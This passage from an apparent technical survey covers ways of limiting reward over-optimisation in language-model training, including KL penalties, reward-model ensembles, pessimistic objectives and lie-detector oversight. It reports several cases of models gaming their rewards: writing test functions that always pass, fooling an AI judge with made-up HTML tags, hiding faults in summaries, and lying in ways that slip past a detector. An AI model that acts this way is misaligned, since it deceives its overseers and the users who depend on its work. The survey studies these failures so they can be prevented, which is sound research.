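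The penalty also treats a rare bad answer the same as a rare good one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes this precise for a judge that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If the correct answers and the accepted errors swapped roles, the scores, the reference policy and the penalty would all stay the same, so training would go the same way. An update that reduced errors before the swap would now reduce correct answers. A KL penalty therefore cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers. A small divergence does limit how far the error rate can rise above the reference policy's, but this is reassuring only if the reference policy's rate is low.

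In unfamiliar situations, that rate may be higher than it seems. When a reference policy is trained to predict what people write, its predictions of what a trusted person would do can be uncertain. It then has to give some probability to things that person would never do, which reduces the penalty for doing them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that a KL limit is not reliable for controlling an advanced agent when the reference policy is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. They considered the systems of 2024 too weak to fail in exactly this way, though they found signs in a fine-tuned language model that the result could matter in practice.

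### A penalty or an early stop

A developer can also limit drift by ending the run sooner, so a penalty is only worth having if it gives better answers for the same drift. Gao and colleagues tested this with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, at several penalty strengths. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the proxy score overstated the quality of the answers by more. The researchers left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning runs.

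They are less confident in this result than in their others. In an online discussion of the paper, Leo Gao, posting as leogao, wrote that the result had not appeared under some other training settings, although it had reappeared in other environments. He guessed that the gap was wider because penalised runs need many more steps to drift equally far, and the extra steps "do something weird". Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how much the policy changes at each update, which slows drift, so even the runs with no explicit penalty were partly restrained.

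Later experiments have mostly had similar results. In their study of reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues found that KL penalties between 0.001 and 0.1 made little difference to how much the policy exploited an ordinary judge. A strong enough penalty does stop some faults, but sometimes only by preventing the model from learning much at all. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model trained on coding tasks that learned to define its own test function, which always passed, in 49.8% of its answers. A heavier KL penalty suppressed this behaviour, but accuracy then stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. A strong penalty has looked more useful in training with a lie detector, where it helped keep the policy honest.

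Developers have to decide how much drift to allow, whether they do it by setting the penalty weight β or by choosing when to stop training. The right choice in either case depends on where true quality peaks. Developers can't tell this from the training score, so they still need a held-out judge even when they use a penalty.

### Can the score soar while the policy barely moves?

The penalty rests on the idea that a policy close to its starting point cannot go far wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this fails for some kinds of error. The failure depends on the tail of the scores, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls.

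For an invented example, take the answers that score above some threshold t and raise their combined probability to 1/t. With t = 100, one answer in a hundred now scores over 100, which adds at least about 1 to the average. The table gives the KL divergence this takes when the original chance of exceeding t was 1/t³, a heavy tail, and when it was e^(−t), a light one:

| Threshold t | New share above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
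|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The average score rises by between 1 and 1.5 in every case. As the threshold increases, the KL divergence needed for this gain rises towards 1 with the light tail but falls towards zero with the heavy tail, where the same method can produce a gain of any size. If true quality is light-tailed, a tiny divergence barely changes its average, even as the proxy reward grows without limit. The formula for the best policy also fails with the heavy tail, because its normalising constant, Z, becomes infinite.

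The theorem assumes that the judge's errors make the scores heavy-tailed under the reference policy, that true quality is not heavy-tailed, and that the reward depends only on the finished text, which is usual for language models. It doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality. But it proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think that training will more often drive up both the score and the divergence than find one of them. A model that writes answers of limited length has a finite number of possible answers, so its scores have a maximum. Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on how extreme that maximum is.

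A KL penalty helps more when the tails are light. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that if the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average score can rise at most in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues add that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as β shrinks. This is because, when a score is quality plus error, the term e^(score/β) in the formula splits into one factor for quality and one for error, so the policy selects for quality just as it would without error.

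That result depends mostly on the judge's errors being independent of quality. In one of the paper's examples, the judge makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors are light-tailed and average out to zero, yet the highest scores all go to these middling answers. The paper states that their average quality ends up at 0, the overall mean. It actually ends up at 1, the top of the middling range, but either way quality stops improving however high the score goes.

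Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, a very small gain for a KL divergence of 13. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors that depend on quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

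Capping the scores rules out heavy tails but does not prevent over-optimisation. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges could give at most 9 points, and policies still learned to get 9 for bad answers.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises a model more heavily for making a few answers vastly more likely and is closely related to the chi-squared penalties in some conservative objectives. To create heavy tails, the researchers raised a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping their signs to preserve their order. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, it rose and levelled off. However, they used β = 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence of the orders they used is never smaller than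 KL, so some of the benefit may come from the penalty being stronger rather than from its shape.

### Steering away from sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the policy move, but steer it towards answers that the judge is likely to score accurately. Suppose two summaries are so similar that their true quality differs by at most 0.1, yet the judge scores them 3 points apart. The judge must be wrong about at least one of them. If such pairs make up a share s of the policy's output, the judge's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds a perfect judge's by at least

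2 × (σ(3) − σ(0.1))² × s,

or about 0.37s. A policy sitting on a sharp peak, where small changes to an answer lose many points, produces many such pairs.

Gradient regularisation penalises sharpness directly. The gradient measures how fast the average score changes as each of the model's parameters changes, and the method subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak but large near a sharp one, so training tends to settle on flatter peaks. The method estimates the correction by nudging the parameters along the gradient, computing the gradient again and comparing the two. This lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds taken to generate the answers.

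Reference resets have a similar but less direct effect. The developer keeps the KL penalty but periodically makes the current policy the new reference policy. In a run with a 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient jumped after each reset, then shrank once the score had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward peak became flatter and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers, so the next round began with more accurate scores.

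In theory, resets remove the protection against rare faults. Each full round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(score/β), so two rounds at β = 1 have the same optimum as one at β = 0.5. The probability of the reassuring clause would rise from 5% to 75%. But Ackermann and colleagues found that no fixed β matched the results of resets, so the path training takes matters as well as its theoretical optimum.

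On Reddit summaries, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for that 1-billion-parameter model and helped two of the other three models, but the fourth fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model won 52.8% of comparisons after training with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for that test and also judged it, so these win rates don't measure faults that GPT-4.1 Nano misses.

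School maths problems give firmer evidence, because the researchers could check the answers. They rewarded the model either by a fixed rule or through a small AI judge that had the correct answer in front of it:

| Accuracy on test problems | AI judge, 0.5B model | AI judge, 1.5B model | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
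| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the smaller policy learned to confuse the AI judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The KL penalty greatly improved the larger model's results under the AI judge, which is the best evidence here in its favour. It lowered accuracy under the fixed rule. Gradient regularisation did best in all four cases, but no model in these experiments had more than 3 billion parameters.

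The theory behind it assumes that similar answers have similar quality. Whether this holds depends on what counts as similar, since changing one clause in the hospital summary can hide the infections. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method may favour a peak that is flat but wrong. Concealment could produce such a peak, because a judge who never opens page 31 may reward dozens of reassuring phrases about patient safety equally, leaving no sharp peak to avoid. Moya and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that accepts every answer. The gradient is then zero everywhere, so the method no longer corrects the errors.

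### Which training recipes drop the penalty

Developers have mostly dropped the KL penalty where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason at length about mathematics, rewards only a correct final answer and omits the penalty because such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), whose reward combined accuracy with a format check, omits it because the reference policy did not fit in memory alongside the one in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

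Practice varies even in mathematics. Among the released models that *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares, Polaris-4B used no KL penalty, while DeepScaleR and Open-RS3 did. Some developers keep the penalty for stability. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), runs without it easily collapsed, and a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. Another possible reason is to keep answers varied, but the evidence for that is mixed. In one test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the success rate on a single attempt stayed about the same with a small penalty, but the model solved far fewer problems when given 128 attempts at each.

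Some developers now drop the penalty even when the reward comes from a fallible judge, which is riskier. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty on five sets of tasks, four of them graded by an AI judge. The judge used criteria or answers written by experts, and on one set it was told to ignore an answer's claims to have met the criteria. Scores also rose on tests that the training judge did not grade. On IFBench, where programs check the answers, the score of the version trained to follow complex instructions rose from 72.3% to 76.8%.

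Mehta and Chen did not test the same training with a KL penalty, and they trained only a small set of added weights, which may itself have limited the model's drift. The version trained on questions about documents also gives reason for caution. It completed 8 percentage points more of the office tasks in another benchmark, but the share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. That share fell from 37.3% to 32.5% for the version trained on office tools, which received a lower reward when it made forbidden changes.

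## Do conservative objectives do better?

A KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy, whether the reward model's scores there are based on thousands of comparisons or none. Conservative objectives try to penalise only the departures that few comparisons cover. Most of them use pessimism, which lowers an answer's score when that score is uncertain. The policy can then move far from the reference towards answers whose high scores are well supported, but it gains little from an unfamiliar answer that happens to score well. This uncertainty is hard to estimate because an ordinary reward model gives a single number with no margin of error.

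### Several reward models instead of one

One solution is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see whether they agree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. They combined the five scores in three ways: taking the mean, taking the lowest score (worst-case scoring), and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The mean is the least cautious because one model that badly overrates an answer still raises the average.

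The experiment copied Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Worst-case and variance-penalised scoring showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy.

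Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, and much of the improvement was lost. However, the labels came from the gold judge, so apart from the random flips they contained no bias for all five members to learn.

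In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons instead. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two reward models built from different pretrained models chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretrained model were more likely to overrate the same answers, so an ensemble built from one pretrained model is less diverse than it looks.

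Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so one member could score every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others did. It would then always supply the minimum, and the other four would have no influence. To prevent this, the researchers added a small term to the training loss that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred on zero.

On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting model 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of reward models built from one pretrained model won 87.3% of the time, and an ensemble built from five pretrained models won 90%. The second ensemble requires pretraining five language models, which few developers could afford at the scale of current systems.

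Even the more diverse ensembles missed some faults completely, because every member rewarded them. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the researchers trained a policy to write news summaries that agreed with their source, the summaries became shorter and left out figures. In the case of the hospital report, judges of factual consistency may likewise all reward leaving out the infections, since a summary with no figures cannot get a figure wrong.

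Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models measure uncertainty well when two responses are hard to rank, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate the same trend. For example, if people tended to prefer slightly longer summaries in the training data, every model may score much longer ones higher still.

Adding more members does not solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the procedure could produce. If that average is biased, the policy ends up with the same bias however large the ensemble is. The gap in quality between the two policies shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of members, so quadrupling the ensemble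 halves the bound on the gap. In the worst case, this bound also grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, so a policy that drifts far from the reference model may need a very large ensemble even to remove independent errors.

Ensembles need less computation when their members share more of the network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three output layers did about as well on the gold score as three separate reward models. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) averages one reward model's scores over six wordings of the grading instructions and twelve settings of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the output layer. The six wordings multiplied the computation by six, but the twelve dropout settings added only 7% to the scoring time. In a small test, the gold score rose throughout training with PIRA, while with an ordinary reward model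 it rose and then fell. However, the gold judge was a larger model from the same family as the reward model, so the two may have shared errors.

### One formula for caution

The three ways of combining scores look like separate rules of thumb, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula. They treat an answer's score r as uncertain, with a probability for each possible value. An imaginary adversary may shift these probabilities towards low scores, but pays β times the KL divergence between the shifted probabilities and the original ones. The lowest total the adversary can reach is the answer's effective reward:

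effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible scores. With an ensemble, each member's score counts as one equally likely possibility.

When β is very large, changing the probabilities costs too much and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance-penalised rule. Here are three invented sets of scores, with β = 1:

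| Scores from three judges | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus half the variance | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 3, −2 | 1.33 | −2 | −1.44 | −0.91 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, exp(−3) is about 0.05 and exp(2) is about 7.4. The three terms average 2.5, and the negative logarithm of that average is about −0.91. The mean ranks this answer above the first one, but all three cautious rules rank it below because they give extra weight to the dissenting judge.

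The third row could be an excellent summary or one with a fault that all three judges miss. No rule in the table can distinguish the two cases, because the three scores are the same in both. Making the rule more cautious doesn't help, since three identical scores give the same effective reward for every β.

Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's result is only as accurate as the probabilities put into it. Estimates from only a few judges are also unreliable. With five judges and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether setting the variance penalty with the formula gives better policies than tuning it by hand.

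### Answers with little coverage

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to check how often the comparisons included similar answers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in chi-squared preference optimisation, a variant of DPO. Both the KL divergence and DPO's score use the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability. The chi-squared divergence depends on the average of the ratio itself, so it grows much faster when a rare answer becomes common. The new method adds the ratio to the logarithm in DPO's score and limits how far apart two scores can be.

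The average ratio, called the coverage coefficient, indicates how well the comparisons cover a policy's answers. Suppose the reference policy wrote the answers that the judges compared, and the reassuring clause about patient safety appeared in one in a thousand hospital summaries. About 20 of 10,000 comparisons would then include it. A policy that uses the clause 75% of the time has a coverage coefficient of about 563. If the clause had appeared in a fifth of the summaries, the coefficient would be 2.9. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coefficient, so the first case requires nearly 200 times as many.

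The new objective combines the chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty of the same strength. For the two examples used earlier to illustrate the KL penalty, its best policies are:

| Fault | Starting share | KL penalty alone | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, scores 4 points higher, β = 0.5 | 0.1% | 75% | 0.7% |
| Common, scores 1 point higher, β = 1 | 20% | 40% | 29% |

The rare fault stays rare because its probability can grow only roughly in proportion to its advantage divided by β, not exponentially. But the method also holds a rare and excellent answer to 0.7%. To raise that answer to 75%, a developer would have to lower β to about 0.005, which would let a rare fault with the same score grow just as much. The common fault still becomes more common, because the judges saw it often and liked it.

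Huang and colleagues prove that the method's policy will, with high probability, be nearly as good as any policy the comparisons cover well. The shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. Ordinary DPO has no such guarantee unless the data cover every policy it might produce. The theorem assumes that the trained model can represent the best policy for the new objective and that the scores stay within a fixed range. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, and the best β depends on quantities a developer doesn't know.

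The most important assumption is that the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward as the score. This allows for noise but not for an error that all the judges share. If none of them reaches page 31 of the hospital report, the "true reward" in the theorem is the reward as they see it, and a policy that hides the infections can still satisfy the guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no method can achieve a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. Their experiments compare the method with DPO on only one task, the Reddit summaries, so the case for it is mainly theoretical.

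### Imitating good answers

A simpler change to DPO is to add a supervised loss, which trains the policy to imitate chosen examples, usually the preferred answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show why this is a form of pessimism. They begin with an adversary looking for a reward model that fits the comparisons but gives the policy a low score. Under certain conditions, choosing the best policy against this adversary is equivalent to minimising the DPO loss plus a supervised loss.

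The paper illustrates the benefit with three possible answers, a, b and c, whose true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0. In the only recorded comparison, a was preferred to b.

| | a | b | c | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.68 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| DPO with imitation of a | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The DPO loss doesn't determine how much probability goes to c, an answer that nobody compared. The imitation loss directs that probability to a, the answer that somebody preferred. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, discussed earlier, showed a similar benefit in practice.

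The guarantee is again that the policy will come close to any policy that the comparisons cover well. Huang and colleagues object that it depends on a convexity condition, roughly that the average of two possible policies is also a possible policy. Neural networks of a fixed size don't satisfy this condition, and Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail without it. The imitation loss may still be useful without the guarantee, since Liu and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO for two series of chat models with about 7 billion parameters, including on AlpacaEval.

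The imitation loss trains the policy to copy the answers labellers preferred, which limits how far the policy can improve on them. If labellers preferred the summary with the reassuring clause, the loss directly teaches the policy to write that clause.

### Discarding what does not predict preference

Some methods try to make the reward model itself harder to exploit. Miao and colleagues, whose outlier measure appeared earlier as a warning sign, use an information bottleneck. Their reward model must compress each answer into a small internal representation before scoring it. Training favours representations that predict which answer people preferred and penalises any other information they retain about the answer. The compression is meant to discard accidental features of the training data.

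During reinforcement learning, a second step uses the outlier measure to penalise each answer for its distance from the starting model's cluster. The distance accounts for the cluster's shape, so the penalty for a deviation is larger in directions where the starting model's answers vary little. Miao and colleagues prove that, within this representation, the penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism. The policy can change its wording freely as long as the representation stays close to the cluster, whereas a KL penalty applies to every change in word probabilities.

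GPT-4 compared the resulting policies. These are the results for Llama 2 7B trained with the bottleneck and the distance penalty, in the order won, tied and lost:

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8 / 29.3 / 10.9% | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4% |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 66.3 / 24.1 / 9.6% | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 45.5 / 37.8 / 16.7% | 51.3 / 33.8 / 14.9% |
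| Bottleneck with KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0% | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2% |

The distance penalty's advantage over a KL penalty was large for helpfulness and small for harmlessness. Without the distance penalty, the bottleneck did not always beat a KL penalty. With Qwen2.5 7B, the bottleneck policy won 29.7% of harmlessness comparisons against a standard reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8%. The bottleneck also made the reward model more accurate on unfamiliar data, by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points on RewardBench.

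GPT-4 again labelled answers as exploitative based on visible faults such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. If the reassuring clause hides a fault and wins comparisons, it predicts preference, so training encourages the reward model to keep it despite the bottleneck. The distance penalty won't remove the clause either if the starting model already writes similar ones, and the penalty may discourage an unusually good answer that lies outside the cluster.

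### Guarding against regret instead of low scores

Cautious objectives can do more harm than the errors they prevent. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute much of this harm to what pessimistic methods protect against. Standard distributionally robust optimisation considers every set of true scores within a given distance of the reward model's scores, and chooses the policy with the best average score in the worst case. Their alternative minimises regret, the gap in average score between the chosen policy and the best policy for the same set of true scores.

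Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reward model scores 1 and 0, and the adversary may change the two scores by a total of 2 points. The standard method gives each answer a probability of 50%, because the adversary can do the most damage by lowering the score of the more probable answer. The regret method gives the first answer 75%. Lowering every policy's score equally adds no regret, because no other policy would have done better as a result, so this method can rely more on the reward model's ranking.

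For training, Wang and colleagues turn this into a bonus added to GRPO's rewards, which favours high-scoring answers that the policy doesn't yet produce often. The adversary's budget grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. They prove that if the reward model ranks all the answers correctly, the regret method does at least as well as the standard one. This shows that the regret method is less needlessly cautious, but not that it protects against faults, because a policy could simply choose the top answer when the ranking is correct. A second theorem limits the regret when the reward model is wrong, but only if the true scores lie within the assumed distance.

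They tested the method by training a model with 0.5 billion parameters against a small reward model, with a larger reward model as the gold judge. The figures are gains over the starting policy, averaged over five runs, at the point in training where the gold score was highest:

| Method | Highest gold score | Training score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret method | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
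| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalised | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.87 | 2.90 |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Both ensembles and the bottleneck did worse than plain GRPO, which seems to contradict the earlier studies. This may be partly because Coste and colleagues reported the score at the end of a long run, while this table gives the highest score during the run. The highest score makes plain GRPO look better because it leaves out the decline that follows. Pessimism is therefore more useful to a developer who has no held-out judge to show where the peak is. This test also used an earlier version of the bottleneck, without the distance penalty.

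The regret method's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to help choose its settings, and the same kind of model later scored it, which gave the method some advantage. Even at its best point, its training score had risen by 1.1 points more than its gold score. Nobody has yet shown that the lead holds for large policies or with human judges.

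### Which faults can uncertainty expose?

These methods work best on answers that are rare in the reward model's training data, and on errors that one reward model makes and others don't. They can therefore prevent much of the over-optimisation that comes from having too few comparisons. Padding is a borderline case. Forty-sentence summaries are rare enough for a coverage penalty to discourage them, but the reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles all scored longer answers higher.

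Conservative objectives have more trouble with omission and concealment, because the judge may have seen many such answers and score them with little uncertainty. Pessimism could even favour concealment. Suppose three judges score the honest hospital summary 4, 4 and 2, because one marks it down for ending on bad news, and all give the summary with the reassuring clause a 3. The honest summary has the higher mean, at 3.33, but its effective reward at β = 1 is only 2.86, so the cautious rule ranks it below the summary that hides the infections, which stays at 3.

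The result changes if the judges have different information. Suppose ten judges score the concealing summary, and only one of them can see page 31. Nine give it a 3 and the tenth gives it −2, while all ten give the honest summary a 2. The concealing summary still has the higher mean, 2.5 to 2, but its effective reward falls to 0.24, so the honest summary wins easily. The same rule would let one mistaken judge cause a good answer to be rejected, so it helps only if dissenting judges tend to know something the others don't, which won't happen if all ten are copies of a reward model trained on the first ten pages.

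## Can the signal be changed so that hiding stops paying?

If none of the judges has opened page 31 of the hospital report, combining their scores more carefully won't reveal the infections. The developer has to change what the judges see or what earns a reward. Sometimes the fix is obvious, such as giving judges the passages they lacked in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. But a developer who can't have every answer checked thoroughly must choose which ones to check that way, or find a reward that hiding faults doesn't increase.

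### Using a lie detector to label the pairs

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to choose which answers an expert should check. They built 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's log records that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer describes the incident and the other denies it.

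The detector is a probe of the model's internal activity. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples, for which they supplied the truth, and then used it to screen the rest. An expert labeller, who preferred the truth, reviewed the answers it flagged, and a cheap labeller, who preferred a lie if nobody had pointed it out, reviewed the others. The researchers simulated both labellers with a formula that gave an unnoticed lie 2 points, the truth 1 point and a caught lie −1.

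Under the Bradley–Terry model, an unnoticed lie then beats the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie beats it 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, but its rewards imply 12%.) If the detector catches a share p of the lies, a lie picked at random earns an average of

2 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 2 − 3p.

This is less than the 1 point for the truth once p exceeds a third, so even a mediocre detector might seem good enough. The results for three trained policies show otherwise. The second and third columns follow from the rewards, and the last gives the share of deceptive answers after training:

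| Lies caught during labelling | Average reward for a random lie | Pairs in which the lie wins | Training method | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.29 | 38% | GRPO | 93% |
| 82% | −0.46 | 23% | DPO | 15% |
| 95% | −0.85 | 15% | GRPO | 8% |

In the first row, a random lie earns much less reward on average than the truth, yet the policy lied almost every time. The detection rate is an average over lies written in advance, whereas GRPO reinforces whichever of the policy's own answers score highest. If each lie independently had a 43% chance of going undetected, 99% of groups of eight lies would include at least one undetected lie. The reward model has learned from the labels which kinds of lie tend to go undetected, so it scores them highly and training makes them more common.

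In general, more than 85% of answers were deceptive under GRPO once the detector caught less than about three-quarters of the lies. Under DPO, the share stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. DPO has less opportunity to find what the detector misses because it never scores new answers.

GRPO also produced honest policies when the detector was accurate enough or the KL penalty strong enough. With a detection rate of about 68%, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty's coefficient, β, was below 0.05, but deception fell towards zero as β increased. With a detection rate of about 91%, the penalty made much less difference, probably because too few lies had escaped detection for the reward model to learn from them. Reaching 91% meant wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers instead of 0.1%. Cundy and Gleave recommend a strong penalty only if the developer trusts the reference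 model to be honest, since the penalty also preserves that model's faults.

A reward model that learned the exact rewards generally led to more deception at the same detection rate, presumably because it reproduced the labels more faithfully, including those that missed deception. Penalising a model's visible reasoning carries a similar risk, because the model can learn to omit the penalised content while still exploiting the reward.

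Larger models have given better results. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, holding the KL divergence at about 0.15. With the detector's threshold set to catch 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Even 14% is far above the 1% that such a detector should miss if the policy lied every time, so the trained policy's lies must have differed from those used to set the threshold. Training may have selected lies that the detector misses, or the detector may work less well on the model's own writing.

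They also found that developers could skip the expert during this stage and give every flagged answer a low reward, without a statistically significant increase in deception. That makes false alarms more harmful, because no expert corrects the low reward when the detector flags an honest answer. False alarms rose to impractical levels when the detector was trained on a different kind of data than the policy.

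Ordinary tests of lie detectors do not show whether the detectors will still work once models are trained against them. *Did you lie?* (2026), for instance, evaluates detectors on models that researchers prompted or trained to lie, but not on models trained against the detectors. It names that test as an important next step.

### Asking again once the consequences are known

A lie that nobody notices during a conversation may become obvious later. If an assistant falsely promises that a television has 8K resolution, a customer who buys it will find out when it arrives. If the customer rates the assistant only then, the false promise no longer gets a good rating.

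*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built this delay into training. A language model played a customer who needed a particular feature, talked to a shopping assistant and chose one of three products or none. After seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the feature, the customer judged which of two assistants had given better service. In the comparison group, the customer judged before learning the outcome. In the theory of limited observation, the outcome supplies information missing from the judge's log.

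The outcomes are simulated, so no real people have to suffer bad purchases. The method can still work if the simulation contains mistakes, as long as the simulation does not rely on the assistant's claims. Exaggerating then changes what the customer expects but not the simulated outcome. However, if the simulation overrates a product, training will favour steering customers towards it.

Under immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their choices fell below zero. To check this with real people, the researchers recruited 200 participants for ten shopping scenarios. Each participant talked to one of two assistants with 8 billion parameters, rated it, learned whether any product they bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could also return the product, which gave a regret rate. Buying nothing had a true value of 0,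 and buying an unsuitable product had a true value of −1. A suitable product was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
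| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why developers can miss this problem. People rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the conversation, so a trial that collected only those ratings would have given developers no reason to prefer the better one. OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update relied partly on such immediate reactions.

Training on feedback given with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

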